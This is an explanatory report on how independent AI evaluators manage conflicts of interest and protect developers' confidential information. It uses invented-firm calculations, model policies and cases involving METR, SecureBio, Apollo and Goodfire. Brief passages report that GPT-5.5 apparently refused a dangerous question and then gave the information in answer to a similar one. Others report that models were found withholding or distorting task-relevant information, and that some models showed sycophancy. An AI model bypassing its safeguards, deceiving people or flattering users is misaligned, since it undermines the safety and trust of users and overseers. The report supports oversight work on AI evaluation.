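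METR once accepted donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers and keeping such gifts below half its funding. It now refuses all such donations. AVERI accepts them, and Brundage told Fortune that the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but many employees of AI companies also own shares in them. METR's rule means it does not have to judge whether a donor's wish for accountability outweighs their financial interest. AVERI has less need of such a rule as long as it campaigns for audits and does not carry them out.

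Refusing fees is the stronger safeguard for an evaluator that can raise enough money elsewhere. Most probably cannot, and for them a fixed price paid on dates unrelated to publication is a reasonable second best. SecureBio recovers only its costs, which falls between the two. It earns no profit from an extra engagement, but developers' money may still pay some of its salaries, and without a surplus it is harder to save in case a client leaves. Under all of these policies, evaluators still depend on developers for access.

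### How much dependence is too much

Developer A pays the invented firm $5.4m. Whether that looks alarming depends on the total against which the firm compares it:

Share of all income: 5.4 ÷ 12.0 = 45%

Share of developer fees: 5.4 ÷ (5.4 + 2.4 + 0.6) = 5.4 ÷ 8.4 = 64%

The firm's fee dependence on A is 45%, the share of its income it would lose if A left. A's share of client fees alone is 64%. The figures differ because the firm's income also includes $3.6m of grants. If the donors restricted that money to a particular research project, it could not replace A's fees, and 64% would be the better guide to the pressure on the evaluation team. The firm should publish both figures.

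The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants sets thresholds for the share of an audit firm's total fees that comes from one client. The threshold is 15% for clients that are public interest entities, such as listed companies and banks, and 30% over five years for other audit clients.

After two consecutive years above 15%, the firm must discuss the situation with the people who oversee the client's management. It must also consider whether a review by an outside accountant, before the firm issues its opinion on the second year, would reduce the threat to its independence enough. If so, it must arrange the review. After five consecutive years, the firm must stop auditing the client unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to continue, a regulator or professional body agrees, and outside reviews go on. The code also provides for public disclosure of the dependence.

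The code counts fees but not grants, so A's comparable share of the hypothetical firm's income is 64%, more than four times the 15% threshold. B's share, at 29%, is also too high. To bring A down to 15% without losing any of its work, the firm would need $36m in developer fees, so fees from other developers would have to rise from $3.0m to $30.6m.

Evaluators that rely on fees from leading developers would find this limit hard to meet. An evaluator paid equally by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would still get 20% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven clients to keep every share at or below 15%. A strict cap would therefore push evaluators towards other sources of income, such as governments or companies that use AI, or out of the field.

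Evaluators can still adopt the code's response to high dependence, even if they cannot stay within its threshold. When one developer's share exceeds the threshold for two years, a reviewer who takes no money from that developer could read each report on it before publication. The contract would have to give the reviewer access to confidential material, and most developers would want to approve the reviewer. The invented firm could also build a reserve of $2.7m, enough to replace A's fees for six months, so that its managers could consider an unwelcome finding without also planning redundancies.

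The code's five-year limit would be harder to copy because few evaluators can test the most advanced models. A company that must change auditors has many accountants to choose from, but forcing out an evaluator could leave a developer with a weaker test.

### Money that does not arrive as a fee

A developer can have a strong financial hold on an evaluator even when fee dependence is zero. For example, Accenture's Faculty unit evaluates Anthropic while another part of the group promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. The businesses, rather than Anthropic, may pay for some of that work, so a fee calculation would miss that income. Even if Faculty counted every dollar, the result would reassure readers too much, because Accenture has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue and Anthropic's share would fall far below 15%. The managers who run the Anthropic partnership may still care a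 great deal about it.

The accountants' code covers this situation with a separate rule on close business relationships, such as an audit firm, or another firm in its network, marketing the client's products. The code forbids such a relationship unless any financial interest is immaterial and the relationship is insignificant to both sides. The rule does not bind Faculty, which is not auditing Anthropic's accounts, but a similar rule for evaluators would require Accenture to show that the partnership was insignificant or give up one of the roles. That seems a better test than the percentage of a huge company's revenue at stake.

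SecureBio's case is harder because the money supports work that almost everyone wants done. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection division, which looks for signs of new outbreaks in samples such as wastewater. SecureBio's AI division tests models from OpenAI and its competitors. The foundation is legally separate from the company that builds OpenAI's models, but it owns about a quarter of that company, and their boards are almost identical.

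The head of the detection division has publicly defended the grant. He points out that the divisions have separate leaders and budgets, that the money is kept in its own account, and that nobody in detection reviews the AI team's reports before publication. The grant also gives OpenAI no control over what SecureBio publishes. His strongest evidence is that in April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, the AI team published an assessment of GPT-5.5 that documented serious weaknesses in its safeguards. In some cases the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question, then gave the information by answering a similar one.

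One critic argued that disclosing a dependence on developers' money does nothing to fix it, and that a grant lasting several years would have shown more independence than one SecureBio may need to renew. The critic also suggested that the grant could make it easier for OpenAI to keep advancing its models' biological abilities. The head of detection accepted part of this criticism. His largest concern is that OpenAI could point to the grant to deflect outside pressure. Within SecureBio, he worries less about open demands than about staff gradually becoming more generous without being asked. He promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone used the grant to put pressure on the AI team. He also pointed out that developers often pay for the AI team's evaluations, with no separate division between the money and the evaluators.

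The April report is good evidence against crude interference, since SecureBio published it when it had most to lose. It cannot rule out drift, because nobody knows what the team would have written without the grant. The separation is weakest among SecureBio's leaders, because losing $17.2 million would matter to anyone responsible for the whole organisation. SecureBio could strengthen the separation by having outsiders compare the tone of its reports on OpenAI and on other developers.

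The head of detection estimated that refusing OpenAI's grant would have delayed the work by about six months. He thought it would have been extremely hard to raise enough without any money linked to AI companies, including gifts from Anthropic employees.

It is unclear whether Apollo's published rule would have barred such a grant. Apollo refuses miscellaneous grants from organisations for which it runs evaluations, which, read literally, covers OpenAI but not its foundation. Extending the rule to affiliates would close the gap. Conflict checks need to cover affiliates too.

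Intermediaries can obscure the source of money in the same way. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio's AI team received several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum" (apparently the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group) for research on AI agents and operational security. Funding through a shared body weakens the tie to any one developer, so it should reduce the temptation to favour one client over another. It does much less to reduce the temptation to go easy on the industry as a whole, because the forum's members are the companies that SecureBio tests.

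An evaluator should therefore count industry grants as income from developers. If $0.9m of the invented firm's grants came from a body that A, B and C funded, the three developers' combined share of the firm's income would rise from 70% ($8.4m of $12.0m) to 77.5% ($9.3m), but their individual shares would not change.

Mueller and Donoughe also describe work that makes SecureBio a supplier as well as an evaluator. It licenses its tests to several developers and has given them datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics to help them filter what their models learn. This probably makes the models safer. But if SecureBio later tests a model trained with the help of this material, a bad result may reflect on its own product. Different staff could do the testing, and the report could state what SecureBio supplied.

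### When a developer wants to buy the evaluator

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire as staff tried to understand the company's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Citing that report, the Chinese technology site IT之家 wrote in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming another kind of partnership. The companies did not agree on a sale, and Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire one of its four embedded assessors.

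Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested $1 million in it in 2025. This is probably the smaller problem, since Anthropic's holding can be only a small fraction of Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

The possible sale to OpenAI involves far more money. The reported price was over four times the February valuation, so an employee whose shares were worth $100,000 in February might have received more than $400,000. This can matter even if nobody made a promise. Goodfire's shareholders know that OpenAI was interested once and might be again, and a hostile assessment would hardly encourage another offer. But Goodfire turned down the money, and its plan to sell to several developers gives it a commercial reason to look independent. Mowshowitz advised readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives from the refusal.

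Goodfire may not be the only case. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relays a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security auditor with which it had worked on a security programme. Rules on payments do not cover possible acquisitions. An evaluator could refuse to discuss selling itself to a developer while working for it and for a year afterwards. If talks have already taken place, the evaluator could wait a year before accepting an engagement, or disclose the talks and limit its role to advice. Its other clients also need a contract term that lets them leave and recover their confidential material if a competitor buys the evaluator.

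### Shares, families, offices and jobs

Recusal can deal with most personal ties, but the details of the rule matter.

Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on that organisation's evaluation, but its published wording does not bar them from working on a rival's. Someone with shares in OpenAI could therefore test an Anthropic model, despite having a conflict. A better rule would exclude her from both evaluations, but it would also keep a shareholder in any large developer off most of an evaluator's projects.

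Selling the shares removes the conflict, but is not always possible. Employees who leave a private company often keep shares they can sell only when the company allows it. An evaluator can hire such a person for research that does not involve judging developers and set a date to review her position. Broad investment funds need an exception, because almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google and Meta.

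Shares held by an employee's partner should count as the employee's own. The accountants' code bans financial interests in audit clients for the audit team's immediate family as well as for the team. If an employee's partner works for a developer, the natural remedy is to recuse the employee from that developer's engagements. This should apply to the managers who approve reports as well as the testers.

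Friendships are harder to regulate, and a small field that banned them would lose many of its experts. METR disclosed that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and NPR reports that METR's new conflict policy weighs "required skills and potential bias". That is sensible as long as someone other than the team leader weighs them. To protect her privacy, an employee can disclose a friendship to one designated person, and a colleague without such a tie can check any judgement she makes beyond simple scoring.

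These rules are still needed when developers screen evaluators' staff. OpenAI may screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest, but it has most reason to worry about ties to its competitors, such as a researcher whose husband works for Anthropic. Transluce itself has to check for ties to OpenAI, such as a husband who works there, because readers of the report have more reason to worry about those.

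Shared offices affect everyone who works there, so recusing individuals would not help. METR, for example, works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. The remedies are locked rooms, separate networks, a rule against discussing engagements in common areas and, if those are not enough, moving out. The problem is worse for embedded evaluators, who spend weeks or months among the people whose work they judge. Auditors call this a familiarity threat and rotate senior staff off a client after several years. Evaluators could rotate embedded staff after several months and have someone who has never worked at the developer review their report.

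Job moves can create a conflict in either direction. Someone who arrives from a developer may have shares, friends or a grievance there, and may have helped to build the system under test. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Experience like his is useful to an evaluator because he knows the company. A cooling-off period gives inside knowledge time to become outdated and loyalties time to weaken before someone evaluates a former employer. Two years would be cautious in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

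Staff moving from evaluators to developers may be the greater risk, because developers pay much more. Barnes wrote that AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay made it harder for METR to recruit. A tester who hopes for such a job has a reason to impress the developer, and a policy on payments will not detect that motive. The accountants' code requires members of an audit team to tell their firm when they begin employment negotiations with the client. An evaluator can adopt the same rule and remove the person from the engagement at once. It can also ask the developer to agree not to recruit members of the team for a year. US law puts similar pressure on audit firms, which generally cannot audit a client for a year if a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief.

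### Limits for the invented firm

The invented firm could combine these rules in a short public document:

> **Limits on payments and ties (invented example)**
>
> Developers pay us a fixed price on dates set in the contract. No payment depends on our findings or on whether we publish them. We accept no grants, gifts or investments from developers or their affiliates. We count free use of models as income, at list price, unless we use it to test the provider's own model. We publish each developer's share of our total income and of our developer fees. If a developer provides more than 15% of our developer fees for two years running, a reviewer who receives no money from that developer reads our reports on it before publication. We keep a reserve equal to six months of fees from our largest client. Staff who test models may not own shares in any developer, except through diversified funds,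 and their partners' shares count as their own. They do not work on engagements with a developer that employs their partner or that employed them in the past two years. Anyone who begins to discuss a job with a developer tells us that day and leaves our engagements with it. We do not discuss selling the firm to a developer during an engagement or for a year afterwards.

The hypothetical firm would break several of these rules on the day it adopted them. Two of its staff own shares in B and would need time to sell them. If A and B have exceeded 15% for two years, reports on both would need an outside reviewer. Publishing percentages could also identify a client whose engagement is still secret, so the firm would have to list that client without a name until the work became public.

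The cooling-off period would be the hardest limit for the invented firm to meet. After the conflict check, it had five people for B's test, four to run it and one to review the report. If one of the five had left B eight months earlier, the two-year rule would exclude her and leave no one to review the report. The firm could reasonably relax the rule for a former employee who had no shares and had never worked on the model, provided that an outsider reviewed her part of the test and the report disclosed her previous job at B. It should not make the same exception for shareholders, because their interest in the result lasts as long as they hold the shares.

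## Keeping one developer's confidential information away from its rivals

A two-year wait for former employees of a developer guards against loyalty or a grudge, but it does not address the confidential information that an evaluator's own tester, however impartial, remembers from working for developer A last month. Evaluators that serve competing developers therefore also need an information barrier, meaning rules and technical controls that stop staff on one engagement from seeing material from another.

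### What a rival would want to know

An evaluator can learn what an unreleased model can do, when the developer plans to release it and how the developer trained it. If developer B knew that developer A's next model was much better at programming, B could launch its own model sooner or cut its prices. B could make similar use of A's release date, which a tester can often guess from the deadline for her report. Both secrets lose nearly all their value on the day A releases the model. A training method can stay valuable for much longer, because customers cannot see how A trained the model.

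Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a developer that suddenly learned everything the field would discover in the next six months could get the same performance with about 40% less computing:

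1 − 2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.41

One tester could take only a small part of a developer's confidential knowledge, but saving a rival even a few per cent of the cost of a large training run would be worth a lot of money.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding much of the evidence in METR's November 2026 report on how fast the company is improving its models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

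A developer cannot solve the problem by telling evaluators nothing. Bucknall and colleagues express the difficulty in set notation. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The information an evaluator needs can overlap with what a developer wants to keep confidential, including its architecture, training methods and training data. For instance, an evaluator may need to know whether its test questions appeared in the training data, because a model that has already seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

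The barrier that keeps clients' secrets apart also has to keep the evaluator's private tests away from clients. If a developer records a test's questions and trains a model on them, the model's score no longer means much, and the developer gains an unfair lead over rivals that take the same test.

### Need-to-know access

The mildest control, which developers apply to evaluators in different ways, gives each person only the information their task requires. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and said none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that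 assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This seems better than a list of employees approved to talk to the team, because evaluators can follow unexpected leads and the developer does not have to guess in advance which employees will have useful information.

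The developer's own employees also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, disputed the company's reasons. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

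The three fired OpenAI employees called the stated reasons pretexts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Outsiders have little way to tell which account is right. A written list of what employees may discuss with each evaluator would make such disputes easier to settle.

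### Codenames and METR's six levels

METR has published a description of its confidentiality controls, accurate as of 17 February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR itself, covering relationships with developers, policy work and funding as well as access to models. The tightest restrictions apply to information about unreleased models, including their abilities, the testing timetable and the developer's name. Only researchers working directly on the evaluation may have this information. More of METR's staff can use its own methods, test tasks and software, much of which METR eventually publishes.

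When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it refers to, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". This way, nobody has to decide in the middle of a sentence whether the real name is safe to use.

People can still work out the name behind a codename, so METR also warns its staff about indirect leaks. A calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, or a researcher may bet on a public forecasting site about something she knows from work. Even a truthful denial can leak information, because if staff always said when they had no access to a model, their silence about another model would suggest that they had access to it. METR therefore gives them standard replies to sensitive questions, and each new employee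 practises in a mock interrogation.

METR's limits on the opinions its staff may express are useful for any evaluator with several clients. Staff may say that one developer's model outperformed another's in a METR test if public information supports the statement. Except in official communications, they should not say that no developer has anything close to a certain ability, because a listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could reasonably take the remark as information about those models.

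### Separate teams and machines

METR backs up these habits with technical controls. Only researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's testing software. Labels on documents and chat channels show the confidentiality level, and nobody can share a document outside METR without marking it for release. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong.

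In embedded evaluations, using the developer's own equipment helps keep its information separate. Anthropic has given the six METR researchers company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Files that stay on Anthropic's machines cannot end up in METR's shared folders by accident. METR would still need rules on notes, conversations and the managers who supervise staff at more than one developer.

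METR's controls look careful, but readers have limited evidence of how well they work. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over several months. METR could add some evidence by publishing a yearly count of the slips it logs, without details that would identify a client. METR's description of its controls predates the embedded work that began in October, so it needs an update on how the new team reports to METR's managers.

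### Cooling-off periods

Locked folders cannot make a tester forget, but a cooling-off period gives what she remembers time to lose its value.

The right length for a waiting period depends on the secret. Six months is probably enough for a release date or the abilities of an unreleased model, since developers replace their models every few months. It may be too short for an important training method that competitors have not discovered. A single period for everyone is easy to check, but it will be too long for some people and too short for others.

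The firm invented for the conflict-check example shows how quickly a fixed period can use up a small team. It had five people available for developer B's test, which needed four testers and a reviewer. Suppose the hypothetical firm also forbids staff to test one developer's model within six months of seeing a competitor's confidential material. Three of the five finished a test for developer C on 15 January, and the firm must decide about B on 5 March:

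5 − 3 = 2

The invented firm now has two people for a job that needs four, and nobody to review the report. The other three will be free on 15 July.

| Option for the invented firm | People available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until 15 July | 4 testers and a reviewer | B will probably have released the model |
| Use only the two cleared people | 2 testers | The test takes twice as long or covers half as much |
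| Hire two outsiders | 4 testers | They need conflict checks, and B must trust them with an unreleased model |
| Ask C to agree to an exception | Up to 4 testers and a reviewer | The request may reveal that a rival is about to release a model |
| Apply the wait only to people who know lasting secrets | Depends on what each person saw | Somebody has to judge what each person learned |
| Decline the work | None | B may release the model with less outside testing |

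The best choice is probably to base the wait on what each person knows. Suppose one of the three saw C's training methods, while the other two only tested a model that C released in February. Those two know little that a competitor could not learn by using C's product. The hypothetical firm could clear them, which would give it four testers, and hire an outside reviewer. Its contract with C should already allow the clearance. Otherwise, the firm would be relaxing a protection C relied on.

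This approach depends on the firm recording what each person sees during the engagement, when it has no reason to understate it. If the firm asks later, both it and the person will want the answer that lets the next contract go ahead.

### A ban on working for two developers at once

In October 2026, Reuters reported that developers and evaluators were discussing stricter measures to protect intellectual property. One person familiar with the talks said these included having developers' employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters noted that the negotiations were changing quickly, so its account doesn't establish what the parties agreed to.

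Observers from the developer's staff could catch an evaluator copying a file, but they could not stop her from remembering what it said. They would also see which questions the evaluators asked and which records interested them, and employees might speak less freely in front of a colleague. Requiring evaluators to work on the developer's machines and logging what they open would prevent most copying at a lower cost.

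A ban on working for rival developers at the same time is simple. The developer does not have to trust the evaluator's codenames or locked folders, and may give an exclusive evaluator deeper access in return. Embedded staff would also not have to keep track of which developer told them what.

The ban would cost much more if it covered whole organisations and not just individuals. Suppose the invented firm's work at A came with a ban on all work for A's competitors. The firm would lose its fees from B and C, so its income would fall from $12.0m to $9.0m and its fee dependence on A would rise from 45% to 60%:

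5.4 ÷ 9.0 = 60%

All of the firm's developer fees would come from A. The ban would make leaks less likely but a biased report more likely, and the public would bear most of the harm from that bias.

Barring whole organisations from serving rival developers would also reduce competition among evaluators. Developers could choose only evaluators that no rival had engaged, and a developer could keep a skilled evaluator from its competitors by engaging it first. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would have had to choose between them. One company would have lost an evaluator that already knew its systems, leaving readers without an evaluator that had inside access to both.

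A ban on individuals, with cooling-off periods, therefore seems the better rule. It gives developers most of the protection they want if managers who supervise both teams don't see the confidential details. An evaluator too small to keep two teams apart should accept one embedded engagement at a time and disclose its resulting dependence on that developer.

### METR's overlapping work in 2026

METR's work for OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows how closely such engagements can follow one another.

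| Date | Developer | METR's work | Confidentiality terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | OpenAI | Report on the Hugging Face incident, with the non-profit Redwood Research | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announcement of a six-person embedded team | Anthropic may redact narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture |
| 5 November | Anthropic | Report on the pace of AI development | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
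| 16 November | OpenAI | Plans for two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | METR will work within agreed limits on access, and the alignment assessment starts with a single training run |

The investigations overlapped, as did the announcements. Anthropic supplied internal data for the November report between mid-August and late October, according to ETV Bharat, so the work began while METR was still finishing its report on OpenAI. McCandlish described the November report as separate from the embedded programme, so METR had two lines of work at Anthropic alone.

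METR discloses the overlap in general terms. Its website names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in past risk assessments. METR also said that, in its report on four developers earlier in the year, it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between them.

The statement on partners gives no dates or staff names. According to Mother Jones, two METR researchers took part in the investigation at OpenAI. METR could reassure OpenAI and the public by stating whether either researcher later saw confidential material at Anthropic and, if so, how long afterwards. This would take one sentence and reveal nothing about either company's technology.

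METR (2026) wrote in June that developers benefit when they can share technical details without evaluators passing them on, and that developers can reasonably check reports for accidental leaks. At the time, METR had only an informal understanding with OpenAI about what that review was for. An evaluator that serves rivals should put such an understanding in writing, because a developer worried about a competitor has reason to interpret confidentiality broadly.

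### Evidence from rivals that share an auditor

Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer. An audit firm sees its clients' unpublished accounts and plans, and many of its clients compete with one another.

Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary information spillovers and supplier choice*, found that competitors are less likely to share an audit firm when they have more valuable private information to protect. Kang, Lennox and Pandey, in *Client concerns about information spillovers from sharing audit partners*, found that companies are also wary of having the same partner lead their audit and a rival's.

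These studies measure what clients fear, and companies may avoid a shared auditor even if it would never leak anything. But an evaluator needs its clients' confidence to do its work, so the fear matters even if it is unjustified. The findings about partners also support separating staff within a firm, since clients appear to care who does the work as well as which firm employs them.

AI evaluators have a stronger reason than auditors to keep the teams serving competing clients apart, but fewer staff to do it with. Early knowledge of a company's profits is useful mainly until the company publishes them, while a training method may help a rival for years. A large audit firm can give competing clients different partners and still have hundreds to spare, but an AI evaluator may have only a handful of people who can lead a difficult test.

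### When one client's weakness probably affects another

Barriers between clients can also keep safety information from developers that need it. Developers build their models in similar ways, so a weakness in one often appears in others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint research with Apollo that found models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withholding or distorting information relevant to their tasks. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Models from both companies showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

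Those findings were easy to share because the companies had agreed to publish them. Sharing is harder when an evaluator finds a serious weakness in A's unreleased model and suspects that B, another client, has the same one. Warning B could break the evaluator's agreement with A. If the evaluator stays silent, people who use B's model may remain at risk. The evaluator may also have to test B's model the following week and decide whether to look for the weakness.

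Evaluators can partly address this problem by separating their own methods from the developer's secrets. If an evaluator found a weakness with its own test, it should be free to run that test on every client's model. Under its policy, METR similarly restricts information about a model but shares its own methods more widely among its staff. The contract should state that the evaluator keeps its tests, including improvements it makes during the engagement. The evaluator should not keep a test that works only because the developer explained how it trained its model.

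Running the same test on B helps only if the evaluator is currently working with B. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, can reach developers without a current evaluation. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows a fixed time for a repair and then publishes. When the flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator can warn them all at once. For AI models, a coordinator could send the same notice to every leading developer, including A, so that the list of recipients would not reveal where the evaluator found the weakness.

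A developer might object to paying to make its competitors safer, even though it would receive warnings about weaknesses that evaluators found elsewhere and an incident at one company can bring tighter rules for the whole industry. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because a developer may need to retrain its model to fix a flaw and may not know whether the repair has worked, whereas a software company can often release an update. A fixed deadline could therefore expire before anyone has a remedy, and publishing the details then would mostly help people who want to misuse the models.

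The invented firm could put these terms in its standard contract:

> **Weaknesses that may affect other developers (invented example)**
>
> We keep the tests we bring to this engagement and any improvements that do not reveal your confidential information, and we may use them for other clients. If we find a serious weakness that we believe other developers share, we will tell you first. After 30 days, or 24 hours if the weakness creates an immediate danger to life, we may send a description of it to a neutral coordinator, who will warn all the developers likely to have it. The description will not name you or explain how you train your models. You may correct errors in it and ask us to remove your confidential information, but you may not prevent the warning. We will publish the details only when the developers have had time to act and publication would not make misuse easier.

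The 30-day wait would give A time to protect its users before competitors learned of the problem. Other developers might still guess that the warning came from a test of A's model, especially if A had just delayed a release. The hypothetical firm should explain that risk before A signs, since a developer that feels misled may give its next evaluator less access.

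## Keeping the client list complete and current

A standard contract protects an evaluator's clients only if the evaluator knows who all its clients are. The evaluator uses its client register for both conflict checks and public disclosures, so one missing client can lead to a bad decision and then to a false disclosure.

### What the register records

Each engagement needs its own entry, because a developer may pay for one piece of work and supply only computing for another. The invented firm's entry for its test of developer B's model, codenamed Heron, could look like this:

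| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Developer and affiliates | Developer B, its parent company, its major investors and any former names |
| Dates | Signed 9 March; access from 16 March to 10 April |
| Payment | Fixed price, between $250,000 and $1m |
| Credits and access | Free use of the model for this test only; unreleased version with safety filters off |
| Team | Four testers and a reviewer; nine people excluded |
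| Publication terms | The firm may publish after B has removed confidential information |
| Date when the firm may name B as a client | Already public |
| Date when the firm may name the project | The day B releases the model, or 7 October at the latest |

The payment field gives a range so that staff who consult the register do not learn exactly what each client pays. The hypothetical firm calculates its fee dependence from the exact sums in its accounts.

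The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, includes a company survey whose answer options could be used as values for two of these fields. The survey lists five levels of access, from the ordinary public interface to direct control of a model's internal workings, and six publication arrangements, from complete freedom to publish to findings that stay private. OpenAI selected five of the six arrangements because its terms vary with the evaluator and the stage of testing, and a register with one line per developer could not record that variation.

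OpenAI also said in its survey response that it does not regard free credits as a financial incentive, since testers use them "principally" for its evaluations. That wording allows for other uses, so an evaluator should separately record any credits it spends on its own research.

Former company names matter because someone who searches only for current names will miss older work. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Pattern Labs, which now trades as Irregular, had tested its o3 model. The Chinese developer Z.ai was called Zhipu AI until 2025, as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes in its assessment of a Z.ai model.

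The person who runs conflict checks is the natural owner of the register, provided she earns no commission on contracts. Researchers and sales staff should report changes to her but not edit entries. Because the register links codenames to companies, the evaluator has to guard it as closely as METR guards its relationships with developers under its confidentiality levels.

### When an entry has to change

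A register goes out of date when people don't realize that an event should be recorded in it. Listing the events that require an update, each with a time limit, makes recording them somebody's job. The limits below are suggestions, and the shortest apply where a delay could let a conflicted person keep working.

| Event | Time limit for updating the register | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator signs a contract | Before anyone starts work | Waiting for the first invoice |
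| A developer widens the scope | Before the extra work starts | Treating a new model as part of the old test |
| A developer or its affiliate awards a grant, gift or credits | Five working days after the award | Waiting for the money to arrive |
| The ownership of the evaluator or a developer changes | One working day after the announcement | Waiting for the deal to close |
| An employee arrives from a developer, leaves for one or begins to discuss a job there | The same day | Waiting for the person's start date |

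The deadline for disclosing a change of ownership is one day because such a change can affect every entry at once. Scale AI supplies training data to developers and also tests models, including on public leaderboards that rank rivals. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for roughly 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI group. A list showing Meta as one large customer among several would have been accurate before the deal, but afterward it would have misled readers who did not know that Meta owned almost half the firm, even if Scale had signed no new testing contracts. Within days, journalists reported that Google, another customer, planned to cut its ties with Scale, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its own work with the company.

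Developers' lists can go out of date too. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they commissioned tests from at least one organisation with no financial or governance ties to them. Meta answered yes for Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, and put Scale AI first in its list of eight testers. That answer may have been true, because the other seven may have had no such ties and the institute invited Meta to list everyone who ran relevant tests. But Meta did not mention its stake in Scale AI, and the institute recorded the independence of Meta's evaluators as "not specified".

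### Checking the register every quarter

People may forget time limits, so the owner should also compare the register with other records every three months. She should look for payments in the accounts that have no entry in the register, and for entries that are out of date, such as a contract that has ended.

Suppose the invented firm's register shows developer fees for April to June of $1.35m from A, $0.60m from B and $0.15m from C:

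1.35 + 0.60 + 0.15 = $2.10m

The accounts show $2.22m of income other than grants. The owner traces the missing $0.12m to a security workshop for a small software company that C bought in March. Nobody reported it, because it was not an evaluation and the invoice did not carry C's name. With the workshop included, C's share of the quarter's developer fees rises from 7% to 12%:

0.15 ÷ 2.10 ≈ 7%

(0.15 + 0.12) ÷ 2.22 ≈ 12%

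The hypothetical firm is still far from dependent on C. More usefully, it now knows that it has a second kind of business with C, which its next conflict check would otherwise have missed.

Invoices don't record unpaid work. METR takes no fees from developers, so a search of its financial records would find almost none of its relationships with them. An evaluator in that position can check the register against its confidentiality agreements, its active accounts on developers' systems and any laptops or passes that developers have issued to its staff. Staff declarations cover any relationships missing from these records.

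### Why the public list lags behind

An evaluator's published client list can be incomplete even when its internal register is up to date. Adding a developer's name to the website can reveal that the developer has an unreleased model, so developers write confidentiality clauses that delay disclosure. Some of these clauses are broader than necessary to keep the model secret.

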